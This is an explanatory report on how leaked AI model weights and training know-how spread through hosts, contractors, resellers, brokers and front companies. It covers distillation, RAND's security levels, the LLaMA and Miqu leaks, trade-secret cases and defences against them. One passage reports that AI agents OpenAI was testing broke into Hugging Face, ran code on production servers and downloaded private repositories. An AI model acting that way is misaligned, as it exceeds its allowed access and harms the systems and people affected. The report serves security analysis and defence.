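# How leaked AI model weights and know-how spread through intermediaries, and how to stop it

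## What can spread and who carries it

Companies that build advanced AI models try to control who uses them and who learns how to build them. They can lose that control when someone copies the finished model, an engineer takes the training methods to another firm, or a business sells access to the model to customers the developer has refused to serve. In many of these cases, the developer and the final recipient are connected only through a third party, such as a cloud company that runs the model, a data supplier, a reseller or a firm set up to hide the real buyer. Any such party is an intermediary, whether or not it knows what it is passing on.

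The main concern is frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models at the time of their development. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. Someone who obtains a leaked model saves that money and may also escape the developer's safeguards. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but it can't do either on somebody else's private copy. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The resale of access to models is much better documented, but it is not evidence that weights have been stolen.

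### Weights, know-how, access and outputs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. The developer then saves the weights as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things someone needs to abuse a stolen model: computing power and the architecture. The architecture is the layout of the network into which the weights fit, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, as "open-weight" models. Developers cannot recall the file once it is out, whether it was published, released by accident or stolen.

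Know-how is what a developer needs to build a model: training methods, data recipes, code and practical experience, including experience of what does not work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a slightly narrower category, which excludes raw datasets but includes improvements to the initial training, techniques applied afterwards, and ways to run a finished model faster or get better answers from it. A training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or get one of those people to talk. Some know-how is bulky, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich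 and colleagues saw no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

Weights give whoever obtains them a working model at once, whereas a method doesn't provide a model but can be applied to every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before it was published could have made every language model it trained from then on far more usable. Such a lead can last from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else discovers the same thing.

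Model access is the ability to send requests to a model that runs on another party's machines. Customers may use a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests, but they never receive the weights. Model outputs are the text, code, or images that the model returns. One output reveals very little about how to build a competing model, but a few million can serve as training data.

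That use of outputs is called distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Someone sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, often with the written-out reasoning behind them, and adjusts the student's weights until it produces similar answers. Developers commonly use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one round of distillation at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, excluding the student's original training. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or gets round its access restrictions. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat distillation aimed at building a direct competitor as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual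 violation. The student has its own weights and learns only what the answers reveal, so it is not a copy of the teacher. The law and policy journal Just Security points out that the student does not necessarily acquire the teacher's safeguards.

| | One transfer or continuing supply? | Can the developer cut it off? | What the recipient still needs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One transfer is enough | No, once a copy has left its systems | Accelerators (specialised AI chips), the architecture, software to run the model | A very large outbound transfer, access logs, later perhaps a fingerprint |
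| Know-how | One transfer for a compact idea; continuing help for skills that people learn by practice | No, though it goes out of date | Computing power, data, engineers | Few; downloads and job moves may show, a conversation usually does not |
| Model access | Continuing supply | Yes, until a new account replaces the closed one | A means of payment and a connection | Accounts, payments and request logs, many of them in the provider's hands |
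| Model outputs | Each batch is permanent; fresh batches need continuing access | Only future outputs | A model to train, computing power, training skill | Request logs, and resemblances between student and teacher |

A fingerprint is a property of a model that lets an investigator test whether another model was derived from it. The rows overlap because access yields outputs, and weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The third column matters most to a developer that discovers a leak. The developer can close a reseller's accounts the same day and stop at least that supply, but it can't cut off leaked weights this way.

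### Copying a model and running it

An illustrative model with 1 trillion weights, each stored in 1 byte, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. In 2024, RAND already put frontier models in the terabyte range. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can copy the model's 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

To run the model, its holder has to load all the weights into accelerator memory at once. The 1,000 gigabytes of weights alone take up at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. In practice the holder needs more, because every conversation in progress also takes up memory. Renting 16 accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day and serve a modest number of users.

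Improving the model takes even more hardware. Common training software needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. For the same model, that is 16 terabytes, or 200 accelerators, before counting any training data. Methods that adjust only a small part of the weights need less memory and may be enough to strip out safeguards, but they will not produce the next frontier model.

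Copying the weights takes minutes and almost no money, but running the model costs more with every user, and improving it takes a training cluster and people who know how to use one. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of the chips that run them, is more pessimistic and says that a competitor can reuse, fine-tune or serve stolen weights at negligible marginal cost. That is fair when compared with the cost of training. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The hardware requirement keeps out most individuals but does little to stop a company or a state that already has a datacentre.

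### The parties in between

Intermediaries have a place in the chain because they provide something the other parties lack, such as access to the model or method, concealment, a way to pay, an introduction between buyer and seller, or technical help.

Hosts, contractors and suppliers get their access through ordinary work. A host, usually a cloud company or datacentre operator, runs the model on its own machines. As *CloakLM* notes, serving many users spreads a model across rented accelerators, shared datacentres and distant locations. The weights stay the same across millions of requests, so a copy from any one of those sites is as good as the original. A contractor works on the developer's projects or inside its systems and may also provide technical help, since someone who has tuned a training run can explain it to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the risk of a leak to rise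 with the number of employees and contractors who handle a method. A supplier sells the developer things such as training data, test problems or software. If it serves several developers, it learns what each one orders, and an order can reveal part of a recipe.

A broker connects suppliers and buyers for a fee, or resells what it obtains. Brokers make most sense for know-how, because a stolen training method is useless to a thief who lacks the computing power and engineers to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that such a thief could still sell the method to a better-resourced actor, though they raise this as a possibility, not a report of actual sales.

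Access resellers are the best publicly documented intermediaries. They sell use of a developer's model without permission, usually through accounts they control. Customers get a working connection and a way to pay, and they reach the developer only through other people's accounts. Just Security describes commercial proxy services with large networks of fraudulent accounts, and reports that when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned some of them, others replaced them within hours. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that such services mix distillation requests with unrelated legitimate ones, which makes the distillation harder to detect. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries even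 after American developers tightened their controls. Routing services, which send a customer's requests to many model providers through one connection, can look much the same from outside, but they are lawful if the providers have agreed to the arrangement.

A front company hides the real buyer, owner or use. It provides a name, a bank account and a plausible line of business, so that a host or chip seller believes it is dealing with a permitted customer. A transshipment point is a place, or a firm located there, through which goods pass to a destination that the seller would not or could not supply directly. A server in a third country can play a similar role for a file of weights. Recipients of weights or know-how also need accelerators, which have to be physically shipped. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists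 chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of computing power. The same firm may fill several of these roles, such as by reselling access and renting the servers that its customers use for training.

An intermediary's knowledge matters as much as its actions, because that knowledge determines which controls can work. A knowing intermediary understands what it is handing over and hands it over anyway. More guidance will not change its behaviour, but the prospect of losing its accounts or banking services, or of imprisonment, might. A negligent intermediary has missed, or chosen not to look at, signs that a reasonable check would have revealed, such as a new company with no website ordering a thousand accelerators. A legal duty to check can have some effect on negligent intermediaries. This duty usually takes the form of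 a know-your-customer check, in which the seller verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

An unwitting intermediary has done nothing that it could reasonably have known to be wrong. For example, when a reseller mixes ordinary customers' requests with distillation traffic, those customers help to conceal it without knowing. Penalizing them is pointless and unfair. Warnings help, as do technical limits that work regardless of what the intermediary knows, such as ensuring that a host never has a readable copy of the weights. Intermediaries can also move from one category to another. A host that receives a well-founded complaint about a tenant and carries on as before can hardly claim to be unwitting a month later. The three categories can look identical from outside, which is a good reason to question an intermediary before accusing it.

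### Where spread can be slowed

Defenders can act before the weights or know-how are handed over, while they are in transit, or when the recipient tries to use them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded many of the relevant measures by technical readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They were considering a government-ordered halt to AI development, but most of the measures would also help stop leaks from spreading.

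Before the handover, the developer can protect its weights and its methods. Both kinds of protection got a "medium" grade, meaning that real-world use still takes significant effort. Structured access, which gives a limited set of users controlled use of a model while the developer keeps the weights, got a "high". A tamper-resistant hardware module that holds the weights is still to come. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) placed it among the ten most important priorities in AI security. For know-how, this early stage is almost the only one that matters, because nobody can intercept a conversation that has already taken place.

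A terabyte of weights leaving a system that normally sends out short answers is conspicuous, and RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Model access has to be supplied continuously, so the provider can cut it off whenever it notices something wrong. Chips pass through distributors and customs, and Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdle to tracking their shipments.

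A recipient that has the weights or the method still needs computing power. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which is why governments can inspect datacentres and restrict chip sales. Models that run only on particular hardware would add a further barrier, but Barnett and colleagues graded that idea "low", their label for measures without even a working prototype. The amount of hardware needed also falls over time. If the holder of the trillion-weight model could store each weight in half a byte, 7 accelerators would hold it instead of 13, and a distilled student model may be small from the start. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs a datacentre today will need much less hardware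 in a few years, and a file stolen now will still be usable then.

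## How model weights pass through third parties

A developer usually trains a model on one set of machines and runs it for the public on others. It may also give copies to a customer, a government or an outside laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. Each time it hands over a copy, more people can access the weights, and the developer sees less of what they do with them because someone else holds the logs that would show unusual copying.

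### From the training cluster to the model repository

The weights file starts out in a training cluster, where thousands of accelerators work on a single job. According to *CloakLM*, these clusters tend to be uniform and purpose-built, with tighter control over their configuration than the machines that serve customers. The developer's engineers and administrators can read the weights there, and if the developer rents the cluster, some of the owner's staff may be able to as well. Training software saves a complete copy of the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways a thief can get at a model. An employee who takes a copy is liable for breach of confidence and possibly for theft of trade secrets, but no engineer can repay the cost of a frontier model, so the developer bears the loss. Few jobs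 require reading the whole file, so the main thing to watch for is a complete read by an authorised user.

A cloud host receives a model's weights so that it can run the model. Its accelerators need the weights decrypted to compute with them, so an administrator with full control of a machine can read them from memory unless the hardware encrypts that memory. Cloud contracts usually make the host responsible for the buildings and hardware, and the developer responsible for its own accounts and settings. They also tend to cap damages at an amount tied to the fees, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model. If a host's administrator copied the weights from memory, the developer's logs might show nothing, and the evidence would be in the host's records of administrator sessions and outgoing traffic. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence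 services have a history of using state power against organisations on their own soil.

Some customers run the model on their own premises, often because their data must stay on site. The customer's administrators then control the machines, the network and the logs. The licence normally makes the customer liable for a leak, but the developer has to prove that the copy came from that customer rather than another with the same file. If the customer is a government, the developer's staff may not have clearance to inspect the installation, and a state is harder to sue than a company. Gekker and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant modules for weights will allow AI in highly sensitive national security sites where today's protected processors aren't secure enough. For now, the developer may first learn of a leak when the file appears on a public website.

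Outside testers can do most of their work by querying the model. Tests that examine the model's internals, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, need deeper access, but the developer can provide that on its own machines too. A tester that takes a copy of the weights has the same duties as a customer but usually less money to spend on security or pay damages. Warning signs would include a download much larger than the test requires, or a tester's login being used from an unfamiliar place.

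Intermediaries can expose a model to outsiders even if they don't hold its weights. In April 2026, a handful of users in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. According to Fortune (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune describes use of the model but does not mention copied weights.

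A model repository is a website where developers store and share models. Anyone can download its public files, but only the owner, the owner's collaborators and the repository's administrators can access private ones. A leak can therefore happen either when an intruder downloads private files or when someone with a legitimate copy publishes it from a new account. A user who uploads someone else's model is liable, but the repository can usually avoid copyright damages under US law if it removes the file promptly after a complaint.

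In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the best-known repository. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical report, recounts that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but it mentions no stolen weights. Hugging Face said early on that it had no evidence of tampering with public models and was still checking whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Still, an attacker with that much control over a repository could plausibly have reached private models too.

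### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The later Mythos and Hugging Face incidents are not confirmed thefts of weights either.

The case that came closest to a frontier developer's inner circle is not known to involve the transfer of weights. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI says it has found no indication that he improperly accessed or transferred weights, according to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026). The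 charge is still an allegation, and investigators have not established whether anyone else directed the alleged conduct or received recordings.

Older cases also involved secrets other than model weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports no known loss of training data or algorithms. The former Google engineer sentenced by a US judge in September 2026 had stolen trade secrets about the hardware and software of training datacentres, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

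Companies expect attempts to steal their models. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic named state-backed hackers, insiders and job applicants with false identities as threats to its proprietary data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such filings routinely list risks, so this one doesn't show that anyone has tried.

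The empty record is weak evidence against quiet theft by a state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. The record is decent evidence against criminals having stolen and published weights, because publication would be noticed within days.

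Offers of stolen models deserve suspicion because sellers may misrepresent what they have. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and at ITMO University examined illicit services that sold "AI without restrictions" for cyberattacks at $60 to $700. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that the leaked source code of one service revealed an ordinary open model from the French developer Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. The service answered from public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised port scanning and virus generation did not exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

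That service sold a fake hacking tool and did not claim to have a stolen frontier model, but a seller who did could use the same trick. A convincing conversation with the model on offer proves little, because the seller could pass the buyer's questions to the real model through an ordinary account. Even a genuine-looking file could be a renamed public model. An offer becomes credible when someone with access to the original model, normally the developer, confirms that the seller's copy matches it. No one has publicly confirmed such a match for a stolen frontier model offered for sale, and an advertisement alone does not show that the seller has one.

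### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Two well-documented leaks involved files that the developers had given to outsiders. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of the time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and gave copies to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in The Verge that March. People who download a file through a torrent also pass pieces of it to others. Removing a torrent from one website does little to stop the sharing, because the copies are on users' own computers. Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the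 weights. GitHub took the program down, but the torrent kept circulating.

Derived versions appeared within weeks. Volunteers wrote software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University retrained the smallest one to follow instructions, at a reported cost of less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. The makers of Vicuna, another derivative, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so people had to add Meta's original weights to get a working model. They did this to respect Meta's licence, but anyone with the leaked copy could do the addition as easily as an approved researcher. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for most commercial uses, which left little reason to seek out the old files.

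Miqu followed a shorter path. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the 70-billion-weight model to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, as Carl Franzen reported for GamesBeat. He blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer and described the file as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mistral did not publicly demand the file's removal. Instead, Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader credit the company. Users soon converted the file into a format that was easier to retrain and combined it with other models to make larger ones.

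Whether these count as thefts depends on the definition. The customer's employee had no right to publish Miqu, but the customer held the file lawfully, so nobody had to break in. Bengio and colleagues treat "theft or leakage" as separate routes, which is probably why their finding on theft doesn't conflict with RAND's on leaks. Both cases show that a leak through a legitimate recipient is possible and that takedowns do little once copies have spread. They are much weaker evidence about a market. There is no sign that anyone bought either model, and Meta and Mistral had shared them quite freely, which they are unlikely to do with their most dangerous systems.

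### RAND's attackers and five security levels

Developers and researchers still discuss weight security largely in terms RAND set out in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. They also listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. For each pairing of attacker class and method, the experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, a single operation's chance of success against an average technology company with only basic defences.

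The scores helped determine which defences belong to which security level. Each defence first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. For example, if criminal groups score 1 on an attack and leading state agencies score 3, the defence against it first appears at level 4. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably too difficult for any group less capable than the state agencies.

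| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professionals, and capable groups for which the target has low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
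| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The most capable states, when they want a particular target badly |

The levels apply to a whole system, which includes any third party with a copy of the weights, whether or not the developer treats it that way. Level 2 already requires the developer to review its suppliers' security and track copies on its network, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 requires the supply chain to be as secure as the developer itself. A developer gains little from level 4 defences if a customer protects the same weights only at level 2.

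Each additional organisation that holds a model increases the chance of a leak. Suppose that five organisations hold a model and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The true figures are unknown. RAND's experts disagreed most about attacks through supply chains, physical access and human sources, which are the relevant ones here. Their scores for ordinary digital break-ins were fairly close together, and they agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

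Later work has kept the five definitions and mostly tried to add to or correct the analysis around them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses them and presents a scheme to move a system from level 3 to level 4, so that secretly copying the weights would take days or even years instead of minutes or hours. A team from the University of Pennsylvania, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Center for AI Safety has questioned RAND's assumption that the size of the weights makes theft easier to notice. Their paper, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), studies how much easier theft becomes if the attacker compresses the weights. A copy one-tenth the size takes one-tenth of the time to transfer and might not trigger an alarm set for the full size.

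Companies' own safety policies also draw on RAND's advice, though loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises measures based on the RAND report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures should make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and "eventually" for states. The framework scored 0% in the evaluation on whether it set quantitative thresholds for containment. Such a promise is hard for outsiders to check and even harder to extend to a host or customer.

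### Who would want a stolen model

For most businesses, a stolen model is a bad purchase because they can pay the developer for access or download a public model without the legal risk. Competing with the developer on price isn't promising either. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a thief who sold public access would lose to the developer, whose infrastructure is larger and cheaper. He allows an exception for a model the developer has not yet released, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model.

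Criminals have a better reason to want stolen weights, since they could run a private copy without the developer's safeguards, but they can already do this with public models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", the removal of a model's safety constraints, and quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who considers the safeguards of open-weight models effectively meaningless. A criminal would pay extra for stolen weights only if no public model could do the task, and would then have to find the hardware to run them.

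States are the more plausible buyers. They may want to use a model for military or intelligence work without sending their questions to a foreign company, and they can afford a datacentre. They may also fear losing access to foreign models. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which made European alternatives more attractive, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, though he doubts they are worth much while public models trail the frontier by only a few months. The figure is a guess not based on any known sale.

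Rival developers might also want the weights. Banerjee thinks they would learn the architecture but little else about how to build a model, unless the developer had trained it on internal documents that a user could then extract. He may understate the value of the theft a little. A rival could use the stolen model as a teacher for distillation, with no provider able to close its accounts, and could also use it for research. If a model used only inside its developer made AI research five times faster, as in Banerjee's hypothetical example, the thief could get the same speedup.

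Most of these buyers would keep quiet. A state that published a stolen model, or sold public access to it, would risk a diplomatic dispute and let the developer test whether the model was its own. The developer and its competitors would then tighten their security, and Banerjee points out that the thief might not be able to steal again. He sees activists who believe that all models should be free as the exception, because they want to publish. Each additional buyer would also make exposure more likely and the model less exclusive, so a broker would do better selling to one or two rich customers than to hundreds of small ones. Such a trade would leave few public traces, but a lack of traces is not evidence that it exists.

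### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model loses much of its value once an equally good one is free. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in a model with public weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has been about 4 months since January 2026. For cyber tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimates 4 to 7 months, while Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate 5 to 13 months.

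For a model stolen on the day of its release, the lag is the longest the buyer can expect to stay ahead of the public. Finding a buyer, moving the file and getting it to run all shorten that lead. If these steps take 2 months, a lag of 4 months leaves the buyer a lead of 2 months, and a lag of 13 months, the upper end of the Russian estimate, leaves 11. A temporary lead might still justify a high price for a state planning a cyber operation, but a company looking for a long-term product would probably do better to wait.

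Recent releases make waiting easier. Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and iXBT reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it in one set of blind coding tests. According to CBS News, the Chinese developer Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories. Much of this rests on the developers' own claims, and a model with a good average score may still be weak at the one skill a buyer needs. The lag could also grow again if the companies that publish strong models stopped doing so.

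Gekker and colleagues give a much more alarming estimate, that stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That may be right if a country's gain is measured against what it could build alone, but it looks too high for a released model if a comparable one is free within months. The lag argument is weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself. In the first example above, if the model were copied 6 months before its release, the buyer would be ahead of the public for 8 months instead of 2, and possibly much longer if the developer never released it. During that time the buyer could use it to improve its own models, and would keep those gains after the stolen model was out of date.

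## How training methods and expertise reach other developers

Training methods can leave a developer by more routes than weights can, because more people handle the methods. Engineers change jobs, suppliers work for several laboratories at once, and investors ask how a product works before they fund it. Much of this is lawful, and the field would move more slowly without it. The main difficulty is distinguishing the ordinary spread of skill from the theft of secrets.

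### Written and tacit know-how

Written know-how is anything a person could copy, including code, data recipes, hyperparameters and evaluation sets. Data recipes list the sources of training data, their proportions and the rules for filtering them. Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose before a training run, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. Evaluation sets are the private test problems a developer uses to compare versions of its model. A person who copies them could learn which skills the developer is working on and where its model still fails.

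Tacit know-how is the judgement that people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. Suppose a model's error rate jumps halfway through a training run. The team may log that it went back to an earlier copy of the weights and lowered one setting, but probably not why it suspected that setting rather than a dozen others. An engineer who has dealt with ten such failures has a sense of what to check first and when to leave the run alone. A recipient with only the log might copy the fix in a situation where it makes things worse.

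This kind of knowledge usually moves with people because others learn it by working beside someone who has it. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded by relying only on written sources or on a go-between who had never built one. If AI training is similar, a broker can sell documents but not the skill to use them, unless it also supplies an engineer. But code is much easier to reproduce than a laser, and a complete training system with its logs and failed experiments would pass on much of what its developers knew.

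### Departing staff

Employees see the code, documents and results their jobs require, and hear what colleagues discuss. When they leave, they can lawfully take their general skills to a competitor but not their former employer's secrets, though even they may not know exactly which of their knowledge is secret.

The best-documented criminal case is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing datacentres, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets in seven categories. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build and run a training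 cluster.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. Mint reports that prosecutors gave a lower figure at trial, more than 500 files. Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, was emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing training clusters. A document he circulated there described the company's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

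It is much less clear whether either company received the files. Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone. He could have taken both the documents and his experience to a new firm himself, without another intermediary. The convictions establish that he stole the secrets, but not that a Chinese developer used them to train anything.

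The jury also convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts but let the seven theft counts stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). He found too little evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. The indictment's main evidence on this point, a presentation citing Chinese state policy and an application to a government talent programme, dates from November and December 2023. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department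 is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

In an older chip-industry case, the transfer was more complete because the new employer got both the contents of confidential documents and someone who understood them. Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets before he left Broadcom, then consulted them while working for a startup based in China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

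Civil cases often depend on what the new employer did. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that engineers had taken source code and other secrets when they left for jobs at OpenAI. Before a hearing in February 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in a *Notice of Questions for Hearing* that her tentative view was to dismiss the complaint but let xAI amend it. xAI alleged that several employees had downloaded confidential material, but she saw "no indication that OpenAI told them to do so", as quoted in Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. She dismissed the complaint later that month.

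xAI's second attempt focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that he had discussed information connected to Grok 4 and that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood from his work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that it had never obtained any xAI secrets. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains, she held that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The case never reached a trial, so the claims about what the engineers took remain allegations.

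### Suppliers that serve several laboratories

Contractors who work inside a developer's systems can see much the same things as employees on the same project. They may also move to a competitor's project sooner, since their contracts may last only a few months. New clients often value them for what they learned on earlier projects.

Data-labelling suppliers can learn a lot about a model's training without seeing its code. They receive the developer's instructions for the people who write or grade answers, which cover what a good answer looks like, which errors matter, and which subjects need a specialist. Suppliers of training environments provide simulated tasks, such as a mock online shop or a faulty program to repair, in which a model practises and receives a score. These suppliers learn which skills the developer wants next and how it measures success. A supplier that works for several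 laboratories can spread this knowledge without copying any files. For example, a project manager who has found that one kind of instruction produces better data will probably use it again for the next customer.

Mercor, the startup whose stolen information reportedly helped outsiders find Anthropic's Mythos model, is this kind of shared supplier. It recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source routing tool. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, they had used a maintainer's compromised credentials to publish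 malicious versions of the tool, which remained available for roughly 40 minutes.

According to The Next Web (2026), the breach at Mercor may have revealed several laboratories' data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. These reactions show that both customers considered the risk serious, but TechRepublic notes that Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of the exposure. There is no public evidence that a rival developer obtained the material and trained a model with it.

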